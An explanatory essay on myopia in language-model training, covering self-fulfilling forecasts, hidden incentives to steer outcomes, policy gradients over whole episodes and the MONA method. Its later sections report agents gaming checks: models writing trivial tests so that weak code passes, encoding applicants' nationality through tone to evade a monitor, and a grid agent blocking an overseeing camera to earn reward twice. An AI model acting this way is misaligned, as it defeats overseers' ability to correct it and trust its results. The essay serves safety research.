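When a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its predictions can't change the next training token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training consequence-blind. In the two-token example, B is always followed by G, and A is followed by one of four equally likely tokens. Giving B a probability of 0.9 instead of the true 0.4 didn't change how often B appeared, so the loss on the second token stayed at 0.83 nats.

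Now suppose that the software draws the first token from the model's own probabilities, and the text then continues as real texts do after that token. If the model gives B a probability of $b$, it draws A with probability $1-b$, and the expected uncertainty of the second token is

$$(1-b)\ln 4 .$$

Raising $b$ from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts this from 0.83 to 0.14 nats. The total loss may or may not also fall, depending on which first token the software uses to score the first prediction. The table gives totals in nats.

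| First token used for scoring | First token the text continues from | Total, B at 0.4 | Total, B at 0.9 | Best value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | 1.505 | 2.255 | 0.40 |
| Human text | Model's draw | 1.505 | 1.562 | 0.69 |
| Model's draw | Model's draw | 1.505 | 0.464 | 1 |

If the model's draw is used both to score the first prediction and to continue the passage, the model can bring its loss to zero by always writing B. If the first prediction is scored against human text but the passage continues from the model's draw, giving B a probability of 0.9 raises the loss on the first prediction by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. A smaller exaggeration still lowers the total loss, which is 1.281 nats at a probability of 0.69.

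Even weak feedback creates some incentive. Suppose the text continues from the model's draw in one case in a hundred and from human text otherwise, and the first prediction is always scored against human text. The best value for B is then about 0.403. A slight exaggeration barely raises the loss on the first token, because that loss is at its minimum when the prediction matches the true probability. The benefit, however, grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration.

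These totals show what would improve the score, but gradient descent may not find it. The software normally treats the drawn token as fixed, so the gradient of the loss on the second token has no term for how changing $b$ would affect the draw. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden.

### How feedback can enter

A model's outputs can affect what it has to predict, or which models survive, in several ways:

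- The training collection may contain text that the model or its predecessors wrote.
- Developers may deploy a model, collect new data that it has influenced, retrain it and repeat the process.
- People may act on a model's predictions and so change the events that it predicts.
- Developers may train many models and keep those that score best.

*Non-myopia stories* adds a special case in which a model's performance determines which documents it receives next. The model could then improve its overall score by doing badly at first to get easier documents later.

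Training on model-written text can make text more predictable without rewarding models for steering it. Suppose a model trains only on tokens it sampled itself, and gives token B a probability of 0.9 and token A a probability of 0.1. On average, nine in ten samples are B, and each raises the model's score for B by an amount proportional to 0.1. The other is A, which lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, as they would at any other probability. But chance still changes the probabilities, and a token that the model has stopped producing cannot return from its own text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reviews research which found that repeated training on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution. So if text becomes narrower from one generation of models to the next, that doesn't by itself show that any model steered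 it.

Human text in the mixture counteracts the drift. If a share $r$ of each new collection is human text, the previous model wrote the rest, and each new model fits its collection perfectly, then the probabilities change as

$$q_{t+1} = r\,p + (1-r)\,q_t ,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of human text and $q_t$ is the model's distribution after $t$ rounds. A model that starts with B at 0.9 reaches 0.57 after ten rounds if a tenth of the text is human, and almost exactly 0.4 if half of it is. Hardt analyses loops of this kind more generally and works out when the influence of the starting model disappears. Real models also fit their data imperfectly. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which covers language models that help to generate their own later training data, notes that errors in one round affect the data for the next.

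Selection among training runs can reward steering that gradient descent ignores, but only if the model's behaviour can affect the data it is scored on. Steering gives a model no advantage if the developer picks the one with the lowest loss on fixed held-out human text, however many models there are to choose from. But if the developer picks the model that best predicts its own users' behaviour, the choice might favour one that has made its users more predictable. Selection still has very little influence on a network compared with gradient descent, since choosing the best of 1,024 runs amounts to at most 10 yes-or-no decisions.

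### Predictions that make themselves true

When people react to a model's predictions, the model can affect the outcome without writing any of its own training text. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, most readers leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 20 per cent. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, many withdraw their money, and the chance is 95 per cent.

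A forecast is a fixed point if it is correct after people have reacted to it. There are two here, 20 per cent and 95 per cent. A forecast that the sun will rise is also a fixed point, but people wouldn't call it self-fulfilling, because the sun would rise anyway. In the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an author of the post agreed that "self-fulfilling" should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points.

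The expected log loss is 0.500 nats at 20 per cent and 0.199 nats at 95 per cent, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A forecaster that chose its forecast to minimise this loss would announce 95 per cent. The announcement would make a bank run 95 per cent likely, so the forecast would also be exactly right.

The log loss is proper, which means that the true probability is the best forecast of an event whose probability is already fixed. But if the forecast changes the probability, the loss also rewards forecasts that make the event easier to predict.

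When readers respond gradually to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank whose chance of a run, after a forecast of $p$, is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The announced probability of a run equals the resulting probability at three fixed points, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under log loss, announcing 10 or 90 per cent gives an expected loss of 0.325 nats. Announcing 97 per cent gives the lowest expected loss, about 0.252 nats, and makes the chance of a run about 94 per cent. A forecaster that minimised its loss would therefore make a run likely and also overstate the probability of one.

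Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen with any strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probabilities minimise. For each such loss, some pattern of reactions has only one fixed point but makes another forecast score better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. As in the two-token example, this is because a small exaggeration incurs almost no penalty for inaccuracy but changes what happens next in proportion to its size.

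Changing the loss helps only in simple cases. With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a proper loss that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as they like. But this loss penalises the same small error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict badly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small. Since a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, another proper loss would not solve the problem.

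*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also proves that proper scoring is impossible in general when forecasts affect outcomes, and proposes two alternatives. One is to use conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a bank run given how many depositors withdraw. The other is to estimate the divergence between the forecast and the outcomes, and score only that. The log loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the outcome, and only the entropy term favours predictable events. Scoring only the divergence would therefore rate forecasts of 20 and 95 per cent equally if each matched the true probability.

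Another method is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a decision maker who asks two or more predictors what each possible action would lead to. If each predictor is scored on how much more accurate it is than its rivals, an action with easily predicted results helps them all equally, so none gains an advantage. Models trained this way in a toy environment did not learn to influence the outcome, even though the environment rewarded it. Competitive training also stopped models that had already learned to influence the outcome from doing so, and it worked faster and more completely than removing the incentive.

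### The same loss under different training methods

The forecaster that announces 97 per cent compares possible forecasts, taking into account the consequences of making each one. Ordinary training instead moves the forecast towards the outcomes that occurred. In the gradual bank example, a forecast of 50 per cent leads to a run 47.6 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 47.6 per cent, and repeated retraining lowers it to 10 per cent. A forecast of 70 per cent leads to a run 71.8 per cent of the time, and retraining raises it to 90 per cent. The final forecast therefore depends on the starting one, and retraining doesn't favour the fixed point with the lower loss.

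Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that gradient training on observed outcomes behaves the same way. The gradient treats the outcome as a constant, much as myopic training treats earlier hidden states. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle at a fixed point. This is safer than choosing forecasts for their effects, but the fixed point could still be a bad one, such as 90 per cent.

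The incentive to steer returns if the training method learns from how the score changes with the forecast, including changes caused by the forecast's effect on events. Treutlein and Hudson give three examples. The method could estimate an average score for every possible forecast and choose the best. It could use a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that makes outputs more likely when high scores follow them. Or an outer search could adjust the training settings to minimise the loss accumulated over a whole run.

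Repeated retraining does not always converge. Hardt gives the example of a video platform that shows a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time. Suppose quality alone accounts for two minutes of viewing, and every predicted minute adds half a minute. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes and approaches 4. If every predicted minute instead added a minute and a half, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt proves that a sufficient penalty on large predictions stops this growth and makes the predictions proportional to quality. Such a penalty suits a platform that only needs to rank videos. It does not suit a forecaster that has to state true probabilities because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it makes the loss improper even when forecasts influence nothing.

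### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two unit tests that show which training methods reveal an incentive to steer. In both, a learner can give up some performance now to make the next step easier. A learner passes if it doesn't do this.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$ if a hidden state $s$ is 1, and zero if $s$ is 0. The state depends on the learner's previous prediction of $y_2$:

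$$s_{t+1} = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \hat y_{2,t} > 0.5 .$$

The loss is the squared error. An honest learner has an expected total error of $1 + \sigma^2$ per step. A learner that keeps predicting slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ adds 0.25 to its error on $y_2$ but has no error on $y_1$, for a total of 1.25. Cheating gives a lower total error whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. Gradient descent does not reward cheating, because the gradient at each step pulls $\hat y_2$ towards zero and does not account for the next value of $s$.

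The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −1/2. But the standard version of the test trains the learner only for immediate reward, which is always higher if it defects. The learner doesn't see its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

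With gradient-based training alone, learners almost never revealed the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which copies of the best learners periodically replace the worst. This method compared learners only by their loss or reward at the last step before each comparison. With large populations, learners often revealed the incentive in both tests, although the loss, the rewards and each learner's own training had not changed. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this more common. A large population is more likely to include a learner that cooperates by chance, and frequent comparisons give the method more opportunities to copy it.

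Learners failed even when they were compared after every step, which rules out the simple explanation that population-based training adds up rewards over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also exploits a correlation between present cooperation and present reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, which tends to raise its present reward.

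In their worked example, one of five cooperators switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 at first, and the method replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, so the method starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

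To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximise total reward over a period of one or more steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when the period was longer than one step. Judging learners over a longer period can therefore reveal the incentive without copying.

### A short-sighted learner that cooperates

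Krueger and colleagues tested the correlation on its own with Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The learners had no outer loop, ignored all future reward, and acted at random a tenth of the time. Even so, 10 of 30 came to cooperate most of the time.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the learner would estimate an average reward of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its previous action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimate for each action averages over the actions that came before it, so the two estimates can be about equal. In the runs that ended in cooperation, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the others, they were about −0.45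 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

The result depended on an artificial start. Krueger and colleagues started each learner as if it had already defected twice in a row and received the resulting reward of −1/2, and they set the initial state to cooperation. The learners then kept cooperating through runs of 50,000 steps, although nobody has proved that they would do so for ever. Without an initialisation of this kind, they always ended up defecting.

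*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports a related effect between two separate Q-learners that played a prisoner's dilemma about investing in a shared fund. They cooperated under a wide range of payoffs, though they sometimes switched to defection and back. The learners had no memory of past play, so threats of retaliation could not have sustained the cooperation. Although the game is different, this finding makes the first result look less like an accident of one false memory.

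A learner can thus act against its immediate interest without planning ahead or valuing the future. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the Q-learning result as one example of why we should determine what counts as an episode by examining how the training method computes its updates, rather than by intuition. For ordinary next-token training on a fixed collection of text, that examination is reassuring, because there is no state for the model's output to change.

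### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between parallel copies of the environment after every step, a technique they call context swapping. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, rather than its own. Because population-based training compares the learners with one another, cooperating helps a competitor.

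Context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in small populations with frequent comparisons. Populations of ten learners, compared after every step, still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Among the Q-learners, context swapping kept cooperation from ever becoming the more common action.

It did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the system recommended a type of article to one user and tried to predict which type the user would click on. The recommendation increased that type of user's interest in the article's topic and made them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic already interested them. User interests and the mix of users therefore changed under any training method, and the question was whether population-based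 training would make them change more.

Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. Usually, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. A more accurate system might change its users more for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes above 60 per cent accuracy and smaller ones at low accuracy. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

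With context swapping, the changes were about as large and as fast as before. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning worse. Context swapping relies on the copies of the environment staying similar enough for one policy to suit them all, but here each copy developed its own mix of users and interests. The same problem could arise with real users, who would respond differently to different systems.

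### Testing a language model

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a 2023 blog post, Krueger proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma to pretrained language models. "HI-ADS" stands for the hidden incentives in the earlier paper's title. He expected ordinary pretraining to produce a consequence-blind model but thought it might not, for instance if the network had developed goals of its own. The test is hard to apply here because it evaluates training methods, and a pretrained model has already been trained without encountering the game's rewards.

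One option is to describe the game and its goal in a prompt. Krueger thought a failure would then be hard to interpret, since the result might depend on the wording. The other is to train the model further in the game, using reinforcement learning that counts only immediate reward. If the model still cooperated, he would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was malign, and he recommended extreme caution until people had investigated it.

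Imitation makes either version harder to interpret. The training text contains many examples of people giving something up now for a later benefit, and a model that continues such text will cooperate because a person would. A commenter on the post called this a central obstacle because nobody could yet distinguish a model's own behaviour from that of a character it was simulating. The commenter suggested checking whether a surprisingly wide range of prompts led to the same behaviour. The reply proposed using situations so unlike the training text that the model couldn't simply imitate it, such as a game in an invented language. But a model can learn a general habit of patience from human writing and apply it in a new language, so this test wouldn't fully rule out imitation.

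A capable model might also recognise the test, since the paper that introduced it is probably in the training data. Krueger therefore suggested building more complicated environments on the same principle.

The Q-learning result suggests that when a language model cooperates after further training, the cause may be the training method rather than anything the model learned in pretraining. Researchers could check this by training a newly initialised network in the same way. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on a language model.

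## Rewarding whole responses instead of single tokens

In reinforcement learning, a language model usually writes its own response to a prompt instead of predicting existing text, and a person or a program scores the result. Unlike in training on a fixed collection of human text, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can get a higher score by choosing tokens for their effect on the rest of the response.

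### How one score reaches every token

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ the response and $R(x, y)$ its reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right].$$

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses this objective for path-finding problems, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the true path. The expectation is a sum of $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x, y)$ over all possible responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Therefore

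$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right].$$

This formula is called the policy gradient. Next-token training uses the same sum to make a text more likely, but here the model wrote the text, and the reward for the finished response multiplies every term. When a response scores well, training makes all of its tokens more likely in their contexts, including those written long before the part that earned the score. Some of those tokens didn't help, but over many responses, the ones that tend to lead to success become more likely relative to the others.

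Suppose that human answers to a certain kind of problem begin with "The", as in "The answer is 12", 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent begin with "First" and work through the problem. A model that has learned these proportions gets 20 per cent of its answers right when it begins with "The" and 80 per cent when it begins with "First". A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model begins with "First" with probability $b$, its expected reward is

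$$0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1 - b) = 0.2 + 0.6\,b,$$

which is highest when it always begins with "First". The next-token loss on human text would penalise this heavily. Raising $b$ from 0.05 to 0.95 raises the expected loss on the first token from 0.20 to 2.85 nats.

The policy gradient favours "First" from the start. Each correct response that begins with "First" raises the model's score for that word by an amount proportional to 0.95, and each correct response that begins with "The" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.05. The average change is

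$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \; - \; 0.95 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.0285 .$$

If every response earned the same reward, the two terms would cancel, as they do when a model simply trains on its own samples. The difference in later success changes the first token's probability.

However, training can reinforce only what the model samples. In a batch of eight responses, there is a 66 per cent chance that none begins with "First". If every response in a batch receives zero reward, the gradient is zero, no matter how much reward a better strategy would have received.

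Developers often limit how far the model can move from its starting point. In the usual form, which *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model begins with "First" 5 per cent of the time and only the first token can change, the best $b$ satisfies

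$$\frac{b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\, e^{0.6/\beta} .$$

The best $b$ is 0.09 with $\beta = 1$, 0.51 with $\beta = 0.2$, and 0.96 with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty therefore determines how much of the original prediction remains, but giving the reward any weight changes that prediction at least slightly.

### Episode length as horizon

The policy gradient gives the first token credit for a reward that arrives after the last one. The incentive therefore extends over the full length of whatever the developers score as a unit. If a coding agent works for six hours and then receives one score from a set of tests, training reinforces or discourages its first command based partly on consequences six hours later. Carlsmith calls this span the incentivised episode.

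For a single response, the episode ends when the model produces a special end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that the model therefore helps to set its own horizon, unlike a player in a game with a fixed number of moves. Longer responses leave room for reasoning and correction but take more computation. The survey describes two methods of controlling length. ThinkPrune gives no reward to responses over a length limit and lowers the limit each round. LCPO states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it.

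Giving rewards more often does not by itself shorten the horizon. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two rewards for path-finding. An outcome reward gives one point for reaching the goal if every link in the path exists. A process reward gives one point for reaching the goal and subtracts one for each step along a link that doesn't exist. The process reward shows sooner which step was wrong, but a learner that adds up future rewards still counts later ones when it values an early step. To shorten the horizon, developers have to change how far back training passes the rewards.

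After this training, a model's probabilities reflect both how human text continues and which continuations scored well. Reasoning models such as o1 are therefore not pure next-token predictors, although they still produce one token at a time.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) measured this change in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between responses. These models had become worse at predicting ordinary text and concentrated their probability on fewer continuations. Linear probes also predicted the next few tokens of a model's own output more accurately from the hidden states of RLHF models than from those of base models. The paper interprets this as evidence of a kind of blueprint for the response. But it also says that the RLHF models' text is more predictable, which would raise a probe's accuracy even if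 the model planned no further ahead. The narrower text also doesn't show that predictability itself helps the models. If only a few kinds of response score well, training will converge on those, whether or not they are easy to predict.

### The InstructGPT test

In 2022, Murphy and Megan made an early attempt to detect the new incentive in a model's behaviour. They compared OpenAI's GPT-3 models with InstructGPT, versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Their prompts told the model to choose at random between two answers. Answer A might be insults and conspiracy theories, and answer B a friendly offer of help. They recorded only the probabilities of the next token, "A" or "B". Neither letter is offensive, so they reasoned that a model that avoided "A" must be taking into account the text that would follow it.

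Murphy and Megan used 1,088 test prompts, in varied wordings and orders, and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were offensive or both were friendly. The base models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models steered clearly away from the offensive answer and were close to neutral on the control prompts. The fourth, text-curie-001, showed no clear effect. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of prompts suggests, because they built the prompts from about 32 pairs of answers and 25 templates.

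They later realised that a model could avoid "A" without anticipating anything. The insults already appear next to "A" in the prompt, so a model that has learned to avoid letters associated with insults would behave the same way.

How OpenAI trained these models matters even more. Most of them had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had trained them to imitate human demonstrations and those model responses that reviewers had given the top mark, 7 out of 7. A good next-token predictor of such text would also steer. Suppose that a model chooses A and B equally often, and that reviewers give top marks to 10 per cent of the responses that begin with A and 50 per cent of those that begin with B. In the selected text, A then comes first in

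$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 17\%$$

of responses. A model that gives A a probability of 17 per cent predicts this text perfectly and gives up no accuracy on any token.

If a top mark earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the first policy-gradient update in reinforcement learning points in the same direction as next-token training on the top-rated samples. But next-token training uses a fixed collection of selected text, so it stops once A has fallen to 17 per cent. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new responses from the changed model and would go on reducing A towards zero.

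Murphy and Megan had begun a follow-up with prompts that implied the model should repeat the whole answer, not just its letter. They would have counted stronger steering on these prompts as a sign of non-myopia. But a model that only predicts responses selected for top marks could also show this pattern, because responses that repeat the insults would be less likely to earn those marks. To find out whether credit from later rewards causes steering, researchers need to train models on the same rewards with and without that credit.

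### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Google DeepMind in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). MONA works on steps, not tokens. A step is everything the model does before it receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it can be a whole page of text. Within a step, each token still gets credit for the whole step's score.

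An ordinary reinforcement learner in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. MONA drops the sum and instead maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to.

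MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines two or more steps, not enough separately, to earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments and used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training in each.

In one MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. Suppose that simple and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and that the code then earns 0.9 with simple tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with 1.9 points for simple tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, while MONA credits it with 1 point either way. With ordinary training, the models did learn to write very simple tests and code that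 passed them without solving the problem. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The loan experiment is closer to the InstructGPT test. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70 per cent of cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than is possible without nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA models reached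 about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect their performance.

The tone of a summary, like the letter "A", had little value for the step in which the model chose it. Models learned to use tone only when training credited that step with the later reward. This is much better evidence than the 2022 test that a long-horizon incentive affects what models learn, although the horizon was only two steps. However, in a further test with a fixed decision maker, models under ordinary training first learned a way of hinting at nationality that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later learned a better one that needed more.

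The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer horizons but was a small grid with no language model. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's optimisation horizon, it went from failing at the task to doing it properly, and then to blocking the camera. When they made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but even with a lot of noise, it did well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

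The contrast was just as clear when the agent was a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculates the rates from the data released with the original paper. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. These figures confirm the published result but do not replicate it, because they come from the original runs.

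### What the overseer can and cannot see

The perfect approval signal in the grid came from a policy that already did the right thing. Heath replaced it with a learned signal, the difference between one classifier's estimate that an action belonged to intended behaviour and another's that it belonged to hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it completed the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to hack. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have had too little practice.

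MONA can reduce performance even with a good overseer, because it gives the model no credit for a plan whose merit the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose strategies people could no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks people could still detect and correct.

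It also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A model could also flatter the user in a single reply. Developers can shorten the steps so that an overseer can judge each one, but then the overseer has to supply more of the foresight.

### Whether approval brings the long horizon back

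Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued that training on one step at a time does not make a model short-sighted if the score for that step depends on distant consequences. *Non-myopia stories* illustrates this with an AI that adds features to a company's software. A programmer scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An AI that learned to imagine the company's future and choose whatever brought in the most users would score well, so training would reinforce planning for long-term growth even though each episode covers only one feature.

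The argument can be made exact. Let $M(s, a)$ be any approval function, and define an ordinary reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a').$$

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of this reward prefers the same actions as one that maximises $M$ one step at a time. For example, suppose that $\gamma = 1$, that the overseer gives 1.0 to thorough tests and 0.2 to simple ones, and that the best available approval at the next and last step is 0.8 in both cases. The equivalent rewards for the first step are 0.2 and −0.6, and adding the 0.8 available afterwards restores 1.0 and 0.2. So knowing only that an agent is "myopic" doesn't let us rule out any behaviour, because its behaviour depends on where the approval comes from.

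MONA's defenders can accept this, because the method limits whose foresight the model learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. It can raise its score only by taking actions that look better to the overseer at the time. It may well pursue distant results, but by means that the overseer understands and expects to work. It could still try to mislead the overseer, which the proof doesn't rule out. The proof is about what the objective rewards and doesn't guarantee what a trained network will do. MONA's defenders also accept that a model could have learned long-term aims elsewhere, for instance from a character its developers gave it.

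Carlsmith makes a similar argument for short-horizon training. His example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and doesn't know how. An AI that wants only that person's approval of its next suggestion could still get them to their goal, provided they can recognise good suggestions, which is often easier than inventing them. If they judge badly, they are likely to get plans that look good and fail, which Carlsmith considers less dangerous than plans for seizing power. His reasons for doubt include that some plans may be too hard to check and that people could easily turn such a system into a long-term planner.

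An experiment in *MONA* shows where Ngo's objection applies. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with an actual result by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the decision maker and using the copy's success as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, although training still optimised one step at a time. Even an honest forecast can have this effect. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well each summary would work, traders might notice the hidden signal and predict success, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the signal. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and uses it as the approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

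So the reply to Ngo holds to the extent that approval reflects the overseer's own understanding of a plan. It weakens as the overseer relies more on measured outcomes or on predictors that have more information than the overseer, but relying on these is also how developers would get better performance. Nobody has yet measured this trade-off in a realistic language-model task.

### Acting beyond the training episode

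Training on six-hour tasks gives a model an incentive to plan for the next six hours. It may or may not also come to have goals for the following week. Carlsmith distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to train a model to work towards distant goals. He thinks both make goals beyond the episode more likely. Developers already do something like the second when they train a model to refuse to help build a bomb. The conversation lasts a few minutes, but they want the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

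As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied the length of a large language model's training episodes and measured how far past the end of an episode the model's aims extend. Success at tasks longer than those in training would not show that episode length affects those aims, because a model can apply a skill for longer without having any aims beyond the task. Concern about distant harm would not show this either, because the model could have learned it from human writing.

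In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research instil contrasting beliefs in a model to test whether it seeks reward for its own sake. They do this because a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In one well-known case, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A similar design could test how far ahead a model looks. Researchers could give two copies of a model different beliefs about what their present actions will cause after the episode ends, while keeping everything that affects the score the same. If the copies then behaved differently during the episode, that would be evidence that the model takes account of later events for which training never rewarded it.
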